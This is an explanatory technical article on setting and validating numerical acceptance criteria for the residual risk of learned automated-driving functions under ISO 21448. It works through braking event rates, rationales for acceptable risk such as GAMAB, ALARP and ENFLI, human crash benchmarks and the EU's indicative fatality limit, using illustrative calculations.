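# Quantitative acceptance criteria for the residual risk of learned automated-driving functions

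## Residual risk, intended functionality and event rates

A quantitative acceptance criterion for automated driving is a numerical limit on how often a vehicle's behaviour may lead to harm. Engineers need such limits above all for learned functions, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. A typical example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, which will sometimes be wrong even when nothing in it is broken. The acceptance criterion sets the maximum allowed residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the developer has taken every safety measure.

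A car is driving on a motorway in low sun. Its camera network classifies the shadow of a bridge as an obstacle, and the car brakes hard with another car close behind. The camera and processor are working, and the brakes do what the software commands.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the closing report of a four-year investigation by the US road-safety regulator, covers complaints that Tesla cars slowed for no visible reason under adaptive cruise control. The investigation included all 695,000 cars of the relevant models and years, not only those with complaints. Complaints typically described a loss of 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, and many mentioned sunny roads with shadows on them. The regulator did not establish that shadows were the cause, though it noted that some of Tesla's data corresponded with the company's move in mid-2021 from combined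 radar and cameras to cameras alone. Because these were driver-assistance functions, a person was still in charge and usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. An automated driving system (ADS), which corresponds to Levels 3 to 5 on the engineering society SAE's scale, performs the whole driving task while it is active and cannot count on anyone to override it in time.

### Two standards, two kinds of cause

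ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, deals with faults such as a failed sensor or a programming error. It assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as specified, so it does not cover the bridge shadow. For such cases ISO (2022) published a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that has no fault but is inadequate or wrongly specified. The standard's introduction mentions machine learning as a technology to which this applies.

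ISO 21448 covers systems from emergency braking to full automation, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising. It excludes cyber-attacks, deliberate abuse, and older systems with well-established test methods, such as airbags.

In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW argued the safety of its first Level 3 system. They use potholes to illustrate a gap in ISO 26262, which covers them only if the specification requires the car to adapt to bad road surfaces. Otherwise, a car that hits a pothole at full speed has not malfunctioned. ISO concedes that an inadequate function could be considered a systematic fault, but it covers the two in separate standards because the remedies differ. Werling and colleagues find that this separation creates extra work at Level 3 and above, where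 the same components must satisfy both standards.

### Why a rate and not a ban

Engineers working to ISO 26262 resolve every error they identify, but for perception this process would never end. Suppose a system must detect every pedestrian within 50 m and locate each one to within 1 m along the road. Werling and colleagues point out that no current perception system meets this requirement with probability one, and sufficiently intensive testing will find violations. Retraining removes some of them, but a network may still respond unpredictably to new situations and inconsistently to similar ones. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists both weaknesses among the inherent limits of machine learning. Requiring that the system never miss a pedestrian would therefore rule out the function entirely.

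Making the detector more cautious does not solve the problem either. If the network reports obstacles at a lower level of certainty, it will miss fewer pedestrians but brake for more shadows. Both errors need a limit, and meeting one limit makes the other harder to meet.

Even a clean test record leaves the estimated failure rate above zero. In a worked example by Werling and colleagues, a sensor detects all 1,000 pedestrians, and they still assign it a miss probability of 1 in 1,002. They distinguish chance (aleatoric uncertainty), such as whether a pedestrian steps out in front of this car today, from missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), such as how often the sensor fails. Collecting more data will narrow the uncertainty about the sensor's failure rate but will not make the pedestrian less likely to step out. A rate limit deals with chance, while the statistical confidence that a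 developer demands before believing the limit is met deals with missing knowledge.

### From trigger to harm

Between the shadow and an injured driver lie several steps, and each has a name in ISO 21448.

| Step | Meaning | In the bridge-shadow case |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A condition in the scenario that sets off the system's reaction | Low sun throws a sharp shadow across the lane |
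| Functional insufficiency | A gap in the specification, or a limit of technical capability, that the trigger activates | The network confuses dark, sharp-edged patches with solid objects |
| Output insufficiency | The wrong output of one element | The object list contains an obstacle that does not exist |
| Hazardous behaviour | Behaviour of the vehicle that can lead to harm | The car brakes hard on an open road |
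| Hazardous event | The hazard coincides with conditions in which it can do harm | Another car is following closely |
| Harm | Injury to a person | The driver behind cannot stop and suffers a neck injury |

Most shadows do not lead to harm. After the car has braked, three things determine whether anyone is hurt. Exposure is the presence of circumstances in which the braking can do harm, here a car close behind. Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avert the harm, for instance because the driver behind reacts in time. Severity is how badly the collision injures them. Exposure is easily confused with occurrence, the ISO 21448 term for how often the triggering condition arises. On a quiet road at dawn, for example, low sun may be common (high occurrence) while close traffic is rare (low exposure).

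ISO 21448 lets developers set a hazardous behaviour aside if people can generally control its consequences or if it injures nobody. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains in its summary of the standard that unintended emergency braking can cause rear-end collisions, which are neither generally controllable nor harmless. This behaviour therefore needs an acceptance criterion.

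In practice, the causal chain from trigger to harm branches. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, describe ice plates on the roof of a lorry. If the ADS cannot detect the ice, it keeps its normal distance, and the plates may fall on the car. The hazardous behaviour in this case is an omission. If the ice is already falling and the ADS has a badly specified evasive manoeuvre, the car may swerve into the next lane or start to roll over. One trigger can thus lead to several kinds of injury, and either route can lead to injury from ice striking the car. Putze and colleagues also had to define "hazardous behaviour", a term the standard uses without defining. They note that harm in both standards means injury to people and excludes damage to property, so a rear-end collision that only dents two bumpers does not count as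 harm.

### What counts as an event

A figure such as "one event per 100,000 km" could refer to almost any row of that table. The Tesla file shows how far apart the answers lie. NHTSA received 1,182 reports itself. With Tesla's own records added and duplicates removed, the total came to 25,900. It identified no collisions. The closing report gives no mileage, so assume for illustration that each car drove 50,000 km, which makes about 35 billion km in all:

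- Reports to the regulator: one per 29 million km.
- Reports to the regulator or to Tesla: one per 1.3 million km.
- Collisions: none in 35 billion km.

None of these is the rate of unjustified braking, since one owner may report a dozen incidents in a single complaint and another may never complain. The rates also depend on which distance is counted. The alleged defect occurs only while the driver is using the assistance system, so if drivers used it for a fifth of the distance, counting only that fifth makes both report rates five times as high.

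Even "unjustified braking" is too loose. A loss of 10 mph over three seconds is a deceleration of about 1.5 m/s², which a following driver may hardly notice. A loss of 20 mph in one second is about 9 m/s², near the limit of tyres on a dry road. The complaints include both. A definition that testers can apply has to specify a minimum deceleration, a minimum duration and what would have justified the braking. ISO's acceptance criteria allow for this by including the physical parameters that define when a behaviour is hazardous.

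A developer cannot estimate the rate of rare events by counting frequent ones and applying a ratio from another product. In April 2024, Carrier Management (2024) reported that NHTSA had 2,876 complaints of unexpected automatic emergency braking in about 3 million Hondas, along with 47 crashes that might be related, or one crash for every 61 complaints. For a further 295,125 Hondas, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* gives 475 reports and three crashes, or one crash for every 158 reports. The Tesla ratio is zero in 25,900. Complaint files are a poor measure of frequency, and these cover different systems, but the differences are too large to support a common ratio.

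### Kilometres and hours

Once the event has a definition, its rate can be given per kilometre or per hour. Mean speed links the two:

rate per hour = rate per kilometre × mean speed in km/h

One unjustified emergency braking per 100,000 km is one per 2,000 hours at a mean speed of 50 km/h, or one per 1,000 hours at 100 km/h. Converting an hourly rate to a rate per kilometre also depends on speed. Werling and colleagues mention one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours as a limit that a driver-assistance system might have. That is one per 100,000 km on a free motorway at 100 km/h, but one per 20,000 km in a traffic jam at 20 km/h. Civil aviation requires catastrophic failure conditions to stay below one per billion hours, a figure that Putze and colleagues cite for comparison. For a car averaging 50 km/h, that limit would be one per 50 billion km.

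The mean speed has to be total distance divided by total time. A car that covers 100 km of motorway at 100 km/h and 100 km of city streets at 25 km/h has driven 200 km in five hours, so its mean speed is 40 km/h. Averaging the two speeds gives 62.5 km/h and overstates the hourly rate by more than half. The conversion also holds only for the mix of roads used to calculate the mean. If the developer later allows the system to operate in slower traffic, limits per hour and per kilometre that used to be equivalent will no longer be so.

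### One scenario and all driving

A rate over all driving is an average, and it can hide a great deal. Betschinske and colleagues distinguish microscopic risk, the risk in a single scene or scenario, from macroscopic risk, the average risk that a system brings to society. The link between them is how often the car meets each scenario:

average rate = sum over all scenarios of (encounters per kilometre × probability of the event per encounter)

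Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car meets a bridge shadow in low sun once every 500 km and brakes for one in 1,000 of them, which contributes one event per 500,000 km. Suppose it also meets a mirror-polished tanker once every 200,000 km and brakes for one in ten, which contributes one event per 2 million km. In a single encounter, the tanker is 100 times as likely as the shadow to cause braking, but it adds only a quarter as much to the average event rate. Together the two scenarios use up a quarter of a limit of one event per 100,000 km. The rest of the limit has to cover every other scenario on the road, including those nobody has thought of.

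ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Patel and colleagues summarise its aim as evaluating and reducing the risk in hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. Testers can stage a known scenario on a track or in simulation as often as they like. To find unknown ones, they have to drive for long enough in conditions representative of the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which the developer designed the system. Finding them is harder for a learned function, because it has no written rules that an engineer could check for gaps.

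Putze and colleagues point out that the standard also requires that no known scenario put particular road users at unreasonable risk, so a good average is not sufficient. A network that detects adults almost perfectly but often misses people in wheelchairs could meet the average and would still fail this condition.

### Criterion and target

An acceptance criterion specifies how safe the vehicle must be in traffic, for example that it will cause no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres. Developers derive the figure from a risk acceptance principle, such as being at least as safe as comparable systems already on the road. A validation target specifies the result a test must reach. ISO defines it as a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met" and gives the example of an endurance run of a given number of hours without hazardous behaviour. One criterion may need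 several targets, because track tests, simulation and road driving each produce a different kind of result.

The target test distance has to be a good deal longer than the distance in the criterion, though the two are easy to confuse. If the limit is one unjustified braking per 100,000 km, driving 100,000 km without such an event is not enough to pass the car. A car exactly at the limit would manage this 37% of the time, provided that events occur independently and at a constant rate.

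Under ISO 21448, developers first specify the function, identify its hazards and set an acceptance criterion for the residual risk. Next, they look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions and change the design where necessary. They then choose a test strategy with validation targets, evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and then the unknown ones, decide whether to release the function, and monitor the vehicles in use.

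UN Regulation No. 157, on the approval of automated lane keeping systems, requires assessors to be competent in the standard, and according to Putze and colleagues, German law accepts compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment. The 2022 text is the first edition. Work on a second began on 14 October 2025, according to the German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Road vehicles*. ISO's project entry, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, shows a working draft under study from 3 July 2026, with the scope so far unchanged.

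## Choosing how much harm is acceptable

ISO 21448 requires developers to set an acceptance criterion but does not specify its value. A quantitative criterion can be a limit on the rate of harm, A_H. The standard lists four rationales for deriving this limit. Betschinske and colleagues know of only one other, "effectively no fleet incidents", which Stellet, Ebel and Müller proposed in 2023. Each rationale needs a benchmark, which comes from accident statistics, the cost of further safety measures, natural mortality, or the size of the fleet, depending on the rationale.

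A single product shows how much this matters. Suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 cars with a function that drives on motorways without supervision, at a mean speed of 100 km/h, and each owner uses it for 100 hours a year over ten years. The fleet then drives 100 million hours, or 10 billion km. Suppose also that manual driving on the same roads leads to 1.5 deaths per billion km, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a round figure close to the level of German motorways. Driving the whole distance manually would then lead to 15 deaths.

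### At least as good as what exists

GAMAB stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "overall at least as good", and comes from the railways. Some authors call it GAME, with *équivalent* in place of *aussi bon*. A new system must be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in use, though it may be worse in some respects if it makes up for this in others. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) states instead that the new system has to be safer than existing ones, so it is not quite settled whether equal safety is enough.

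The limit depends on which existing system the new function is compared with. Compared with manually driven cars on the motorway, it is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Betschinske and colleagues also mention the acceptance criteria of comparable, established systems as a source. If a competitor had already launched a motorway function with a limit of 0.5 × 10⁻⁷, the newcomer would have to match that limit, which is three times as strict. However, this would not necessarily match the competitor's safety record, because the limit was set before launch and the competitor's cars may have done better or worse.

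### Preventing more harm than the system causes

A positive risk balance means that the system prevents more harm than it causes, compared with driving without it. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) finds that this criterion is attracting more attention than those borrowed from other industries, and traces it to a German ethics commission's 2017 recommendations. Wood, Robbel and colleagues (2019), from eleven companies including BMW, Volkswagen, Baidu and Intel, made a positive risk balance the goal in *Safety First for Automated Driving*, with average human driving performance as the reference. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment* instead compares the system with a state-of-the-art vehicle driven by a human, which is a stricter test if new cars with emergency braking crash less often than the average car on the road.

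The balance can be written as a limit on the deaths that the system itself causes:

rate of deaths caused < share of deaths prevented × death rate of manual driving

If the motorway function would prevent 60% of the 15 deaths, it must cause fewer than nine others, which gives a limit of 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The share prevented is an estimate, usually from simulation, and a developer who overestimates it loosens the limit.

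As Betschinske and colleagues read ISO's worked example, an emergency braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions, because it should not cause more such collisions than it could prevent. They point out that no emergency braking system prevents every rear-end collision, so the comparison needs a further correction.

Total deaths can also fall while the risk to one group rises. Suppose one of the 15 deaths under manual driving is a person on foot, such as a road worker or a stranded motorist. A function that leads to nine deaths, three of them on foot, has a clearly positive balance but triples the risk for people on foot. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving in Urban Environments* addresses this by calculating separate risks for society as a whole, users of automated vehicles and other road users, whom it subdivides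 by how they take part in traffic.

### What further safety would cost

Under the ALARP principle, residual risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. The developer takes each remaining measure that would reduce risk unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The American standard UL 4600 and the British specification PAS 1881, both for automated vehicles, refer to the principle.

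Suppose, with invented prices, that the present design of the motorway function would lead to nine deaths over the life of the fleet:

- An additional radar costs €50 per car, or €5 million in all, and prevents three of the deaths. That is €1.7 million per death prevented.
- A second laser scanner costs €1,000 per car, or €100 million in all, and prevents two more. That is €50 million per death prevented.

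If the authorities value preventing a death at €4 million, the developer must fit the radar. The scanner costs more than twelve times that amount per death prevented, so the developer can argue that its cost is disproportionate. Without it, six deaths remain, or 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the scanner's price fell to €100 per car, it would cost €5 million per death prevented, and refusing it would be much harder to defend. The change in price alone would then lower the limit to 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

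ALARP alone would also allow a dangerous function if every improvement were expensive, so it needs an upper limit on risk from another source. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that applying the principle requires an expected level of risk. ISO 26262 provides one for faults, but estimating the risk from functional insufficiencies is still a research problem. Data on human driving may not reflect the situations automated cars get into, because these cars may behave differently from human drivers.

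### A small addition to natural mortality

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) bases the acceptable risk on the death rate of children and young adolescents, the age group least likely to die, and does not consider traffic or costs. The European railway standard EN 50126 put this rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year. A new technical system may add no more than a twentieth of this, or 10⁻⁵ per person per year, because people live with many such systems at once.

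To convert the annual MEM limit into an hourly rate, the developer needs to know how many hours a person uses the system each year. For an owner who uses the motorway function for 100 hours a year, the limit is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. For a sales representative who uses it for 1,500 hours, the limit is about 7 × 10⁻⁹, which is 15 times as strict for the same car. Child mortality in Western Europe has fallen well below the railway figure, so recalculating the benchmark today would give a lower limit. MEM limits the risk to each individual but not the number of people a manufacturer may expose to that risk.

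### Effectively no fleet incidents

Every limit so far allows a successful product to kill several people. The principle of effectively no fleet incidents (ENFLI) starts from this observation. Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk?*, a German research institute's preview of a 2025 conference talk, argues that the older principles do not fit the record of mature safety-critical systems in cars. Even 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, which looks tiny to an individual driver, leaves a fleet of 100,000 cars with a real chance of an accident. The calculation is short if events are independent:

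probability of at least one event = 1 − e^(−rate × fleet hours)

At a rate of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the probability of at least one death in 100 million hours of operation is 9.5%. At the human benchmark of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, at least one death is practically certain. ENFLI sets the rate low enough that no critical event is expected over the life of the product. If the manufacturer of the motorway function accepts a 1% chance of such an event over the same 100 million hours, the limit is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

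ENFLI normally counts violations of a safety goal, such as "the car shall not brake hard without cause", rather than deaths. ISO 26262 grades these goals by criticality from level A to level D, the highest. Fraunhofer proposes, as one option, to count a violation of a level D goal in full and to give each lower level a tenth of the weight of the one above. If unjustified braking were at level B, a violation would count for one hundredth, and its limit would be 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one violation over the whole life of the fleet.

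Fraunhofer concedes that these levels reflect worst cases, not averages, and that two malfunctions at the same level can differ in how often they injure people. Experts must therefore set the weights by judgement, and the method may be unusable where they cannot reach a reasonable one. The method also departs from the wording of ISO 21448. As Putze and colleagues note, the standard's definition of an acceptance criterion refers only to harm, although its text also applies the term to hazardous behaviour.

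A more basic objection is that the limit depends on sales. If the manufacturer sells a million cars, each must be ten times as safe as before, though no owner faces a greater risk. Such a limit makes sense for a company that wants to avoid a fatal defect and a recall. It is harder to justify as a measure of what society should tolerate, because a small manufacturer could sell a more dangerous car.

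### How far apart the limits are

For the same motorway function, the rationales lead to the following results.

| Rationale | What it counts | Limit per hour | Distance per event at 100 km/h | Events over the life of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMAB, compared with manual driving | All deaths | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 670 million km | 15 |
| MEM, 100 hours of use a year | Deaths of users | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 billion km | 10 |
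| Positive risk balance, 60% of deaths prevented | Deaths the function causes | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 billion km | 9 |
| ALARP, radar fitted | All deaths | 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 billion km | 6 |
| ENFLI, 1% chance of an event | Violations of the most critical safety goals | 0.001 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 trillion km | 0.01 |

The limits from GAMAB, MEM, positive risk balance and ALARP differ by a factor of at most 2.5. They are this close partly by luck, because changing one assumption, such as the hours of use in MEM, can move a limit by more than that. ENFLI is 1,500 times as strict as GAMAB, but it covers only the function's own errors. If a lorry hits a car that is driving correctly and kills someone, the death counts under GAMAB but not under ENFLI. No car that shares the road with human drivers could stay below ENFLI's limit of 10⁻¹⁰ if every crash death counted against it.

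A developer can apply more than one rationale, using a positive risk balance to judge whether the public gains from the function and ENFLI to judge whether the company can tolerate its defects. In either case, a test fleet cannot drive far enough to observe such rates directly. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* treats "safe enough" as an argument and not just a number, and most of that argument is in the assumptions in the table's left-hand column.

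### Building a human benchmark

GAMAB and the positive risk balance both need to know how often people crash. An annex of ISO 21448, as Betschinske and colleagues summarise it, divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year, M, by the number of relevant collisions, A:

B = M / A

B is the average distance between collisions. To be conservative, ISO uses the upper bound for the distance and the lower bound for the number of collisions, which gives the highest estimate of human drivers' safety consistent with the data. A developer then has to adjust the result. The following example uses invented numbers for a country with 100 billion km of motorway traffic and 10,000 rear-end motorway collisions with injuries a year.

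| Step | Distance | Collisions | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All motorway driving | 100 billion km | 10,000 | 10 million km |
| Only dry roads without roadworks, to match the ODD | 60 billion km | 4,000 | 15 million km |
| One in five collisions never reaches the police | 60 billion km | 5,000 | 12 million km |
| Only the 40% that did not follow justified braking | 60 billion km | 2,000 | 30 million km |
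| Safety factor of 2 | – | – | 60 million km |

The final benchmark is six times as strict as the crude one, and both come from the same accident file.

Matching the benchmark to the ODD is often the hardest step. Police reports usually give the weather at the time of a crash, but few countries know how many kilometres people drive in the rain. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2022) criticises benchmarks that average over whole states and leave out the ODD and the characteristics of drivers. In its worked example, including these factors changes the results drastically. The European Commission Joint Research Centre's guidance on the EU's approval rules, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (edited by Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), also warns that breaking accident data down to a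 particular ODD is difficult. It calls on national authorities to give manufacturers better traffic data.

Correcting for unreported crashes raises the human crash rate and so loosens the limit, which may lead a cautious developer to leave the correction out. But an automated fleet logs every contact, so without the correction human drivers seem safer than they are. Comparisons such as Waymo's between its robotaxis and human drivers face the same problem. Police hear of almost every death, most serious injuries and a much smaller share of dented bumpers, so applying one correction factor to crashes of every severity would be wrong.

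The last two rows of the table correspond to factors in ISO's example. The criterion for the example's braking system should cover only collisions that follow braking without cause, so the annex uses a factor below one to remove those that followed justified braking by a human driver. The safety factor is greater than one and makes the criterion stricter than the benchmark. Its size is a judgement and cannot be derived from accident data.

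The distance used also has to suit the group whose risk is being measured. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements* concludes that annual mileage within Germany is the best denominator for all its groups. Dividing pedestrian deaths by the distance cars drive gives the risk that cars impose on pedestrians, whereas using the distance people walk would give the risk of walking, which is of little use for judging a car.

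### The average driver and the careful driver

An average over all human driving includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A system that only matched this average would drive worse than a sober and attentive owner. UN Regulation No. 157 therefore treats a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, attribute this wording to the EU's rules as well, but the texts differ. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, compares them with "a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations" within the ODD. Careful driving appears only later, among the data a manufacturer must consider. The UN text does not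 tie its comparison to a specific ODD, which the review describes as a minor weakness.

The death rate for careful drivers is hard to calculate because the distance they drive is unknown. Suppose that careless or impaired drivers account for 40% of the 1.5 deaths per billion km on the motorway. The rate for everyone else is then 0.95 deaths per billion km if those drivers cover 5% of the distance, and 1.2 if they cover 25%. Breath tests after crashes help estimate the share of deaths, but nobody records how far people drive while distracted.

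The deaths are also hard to sort, because careful drivers die in crashes that others caused. Ciuffo and colleagues add that data on fatal accidents are usually heavily biased, because the people involved, whether responsible or not, do not represent the average competent and careful driver. The reasoning can also become circular, because if "careful" comes to mean avoiding every avoidable crash, the careful driver's rate of avoidable crashes is zero by definition.

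UN Regulation No. 157 avoids this problem by basing its criterion on whether a collision was reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Engineers can answer that for a single scenario, for example by determining whether an attentive driver could still have braked in time when another car cut in at a given distance. But the answer is a yes or no for that scenario, so to get a rate, a developer would have to repeat the exercise for every kind of scenario and weight each result by how often that scenario occurs.

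### The European Union's figure

Regulation 2022/1426 covers transport within a predefined area, transport between fixed hubs, and automated valet parking. Under point 7.1.1 of Annex II, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria for the residual risk in the ODD and must take into account, where available, existing accident data, data on competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art in technology.

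The EU gives only one number, in a footnote to "accident data". For market introduction, a manufacturer could consider a limit of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation. The figure is "indicative", and it is "aggregated" because it combines recent European accident data for cars, trucks, buses and coaches. The manufacturer may use other metrics and methods if it can show that there is no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services and situations. Ciuffo and colleagues mention several alternatives, including deaths per kilometre or per trip, injury rates, collision rates and the energy of impact.

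A limit of one death per 10 million hours equals one per 500 million km at 50 km/h and one per billion km at 100 km/h. The rate at 100 km/h is a third lower than the rate per kilometre assumed for motorway traffic in the example above. At 10 km/h, the speed of a car looking for a parking space, the limit equals one death per 100 million km. A valet parking system that just met this limit would therefore have nearly seven times the death rate per kilometre of the assumed motorway traffic.

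Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that the figure reflects only accident data. It leaves out careful drivers and current technology, both of which manufacturers should consider under the regulation where they have the data. They suggest that a manufacturer could compensate by setting a more ambitious threshold. It might also allow for the public's lower tolerance of crashes by automated vehicles, and tighten its criteria over time. Their guidance is voluntary and allows expert judgement where good data do not exist.

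In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules. It revised some definitions and parts of Annex III and added an Annex V with technical specifications for valet parking. It did not amend Annex II, so point 7.1.1 and the footnote still apply as written in 2022.

The number of cars may change, though. The small-series scheme for driverless vehicles allows no more than 1,500 registrations of a type per year, but the amendment prepares for the approval of valet parking in unlimited numbers. ENFLI is meant to account for fleet size, which a rate limit does not. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, the expected number of deaths is 0.15 for 1,500 vehicles that each operate for 1,000 hours, and ten for 100,000 vehicles.

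### Who should set the number

The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation in Brussels, objected to point 7.1.1 when the regulation was still a draft. It understood that approval authorities would assess whatever criteria a manufacturer chose, but on principle it wanted regulators to set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers to demonstrate that they meet it. The adopted text left manufacturers to set that level.

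ETSC also asked for stricter criteria, based on recent accident data for the specific service and area. Criteria based on old national averages across vehicle types could allow valet parking to be more dangerous than parking is today. ETSC wanted the criteria to require more than the current level of safety and to cover serious injuries as well as deaths, in line with the EU's aim of halving both between 2021 and 2030. It also asked the Commission to review the levels periodically.

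In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) reach a similar conclusion for AI systems in general. They propose that a competent authority publicly set the acceptable probability of failure, and the range of conditions in which it applies, before the developer runs any statistical tests. They argue that the acceptable probability expresses a value judgement, which neither training data nor engineering can provide. If the developer makes this judgement alone, it is hidden in the design, where the people who bear the risk cannot contest it. They compare setting this probability to setting a speed limit, through which society accepts a certain number of accidents in exchange for mobility.

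For an emergency braking system, Levy and Perl adopt aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour rather than derive one from road traffic, and they divide it among glare, damaged lenses and sensor noise. This limit is 100 times as strict as the EU's limit on deaths, and the real difference is larger because few failures of the system would kill anyone. An authority would also have to be precise about units, because the limit is per hour, whereas Levy and Perl's test estimates the probability that the network misclassifies a disturbed image. A camera that takes 30 images per second produces 108,000 in an hour.

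The objection to both proposals is that vehicles and their surroundings differ too much for one figure to suit them all. Ciuffo and colleagues describe the 10⁻⁷ figure as a characteristic of the whole transport system that cannot reflect what is appropriate for a particular service, vehicle type or ODD. They would compare a robotaxi with taxis, an automated lorry with lorries and valet parking with ordinary parking, and have the manufacturer justify the choice. The valet parking calculation above supports this approach, because a figure that is demanding on a motorway is lax in a garage.

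This is a good argument against a single number but a weaker one against public authorities setting the numbers. Governments set different speed limits for motorways and residential streets, and ETSC wants data for each service and area. A regulator could also prescribe how to calculate the number instead of the number itself, for example by dividing the human death rate in the ODD by a fixed safety factor. The manufacturer would still supply the details of its ODD, which it knows best. Choosing the safety factor is the value judgement, and under current EU rules the manufacturer proposes it and the approval authority can only accept or reject the case built on it.

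## Turning a limit on harm into a limit on undesired events per kilometre

A test fleet cannot drive far enough to measure such low rates of injury or death, so developers convert the limit on harm into an event limit, the highest acceptable rate of a hazardous behaviour such as braking without cause. Testers can count these events because they happen far more often than the injuries they lead to. Annex C of ISO 21448 gives a crude and a finer version of this conversion for automatic emergency braking.

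### Counting every braking as a collision

The crude version applies the human benchmark B = M / A (distance driven divided by relevant collisions) directly to the system, which may brake without cause no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. With κ₁ as the safety factor and κ₂ as the factor for collisions after justified braking, the event limit is:

limit = (κ₂ × A) / (κ₁ × M)

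With the invented motorway figures from the previous section, this allows one unjustified braking per 60 million km.

Betschinske and colleagues call this comparison conservative because many unjustified brakings do not end in a collision. Braking for a shadow on an empty road counts in full, even though no vehicle is behind to hit the car.

The comparison is too lenient in two other respects. First, the limit is still based on all rear-end collisions, including those the system cannot prevent. If the system prevents half of them, the limit should be one braking event per 120 million km. Second, hard braking can make people inside the vehicle fall. ISO lists this as a separate hazard, and statistics on rear-end collisions do not include these injuries.

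Overall, the crude version is still much too strict. If one unjustified braking in 100 injures somebody, the crude version overstates the danger by a factor of 100, and correcting for the collisions that the system cannot prevent only halves that overstatement. The developer therefore has to test over a longer distance than necessary.

### From injuries back to braking

The finer version estimates how many unjustified brakings lead to harm. It writes the acceptable rate of harm, A_H, as the rate of the hazardous behaviour multiplied by three probabilities:

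A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

The vertical bar means "given that". Solving for the event limit gives:

R_HB = A_H / [P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)]

- P(E|HB) is the probability of exposure, here that another vehicle is following closely when the car brakes.
- P(C|E) is the probability that nobody brings the situation under control. The letter stands for controllability, but the formula needs the chance that control fails, here that the driver behind does not brake or swerve in time.
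- P(S|C), severity, is the probability that the resulting collision is bad enough to count as harm under the acceptance criterion.

Suppose that A_H is 10⁻⁷ injuries per km, or one per 10 million km, by whichever rationale the developer has chosen. Suppose also that a car is close behind in 20% of unjustified brakings, that its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those cases, and that half of the collisions injure someone. These values are illustrative. The event limit is then:

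R_HB = 10⁻⁷ / (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 10⁻⁷ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per km

This is one unjustified emergency braking per 100,000 km. A fleet at this limit would brake without cause 1,000 times in 100 million km. Another car would be close behind in 200 of these cases, 20 of those would end in a collision, and 10 of the collisions would injure someone. That is one injury per 10 million km, the most the criterion allows.

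The three probabilities apply only to the definition of the event for which they were estimated. If testers lower the deceleration at which braking counts as an event, they will record more events, but the driver behind will cope with a larger share of them. If P(C|E) falls from 0.1 to 0.02 as a result, the limit loosens to one event per 20,000 km. A developer who keeps the old limit with the new definition will fail a system that is safe enough.

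Severity has to match the criterion too. In BMW's framework, Werling and colleagues set separate limits for injuries that are light or worse, severe or worse, and fatal, and the system has to beat human drivers on all of them. They use "or worse" because the probability of a light injury alone falls again at high impact speeds, where severe injuries replace light ones. A developer calculates an event limit from each limit on harm and keeps the strictest. Suppose the car in the example may also cause no more than one death per billion km. If one collision in 500 is fatal, this allows one unjustified braking every 40,000 km, and the injury limit is still stricter. If one in 100 is fatal, it allows only one every 200,000 km, which is stricter than the injury limit.

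### When a probability is wrong

The event limit is only as reliable as the three estimates behind it. The table shows what happens if a developer works to a limit of one braking per 100,000 km but the true probabilities differ from the estimated ones.

| True situation | Share of brakings that injure | Correct event limit | Injuries if the car brakes without cause once per 100,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
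| As estimated | 1% | One per 100,000 km | One per 10 million km |
| A car is close behind three times as often (0.6) | 3% | One per 300,000 km | One per 3.3 million km |
| A car is close behind a third as often (0.067) | 0.33% | One per 33,000 km | One per 30 million km |
| Exposure and failure of control three times as high, every collision injures | 18% | One per 1.8 million km | One per 560,000 km |

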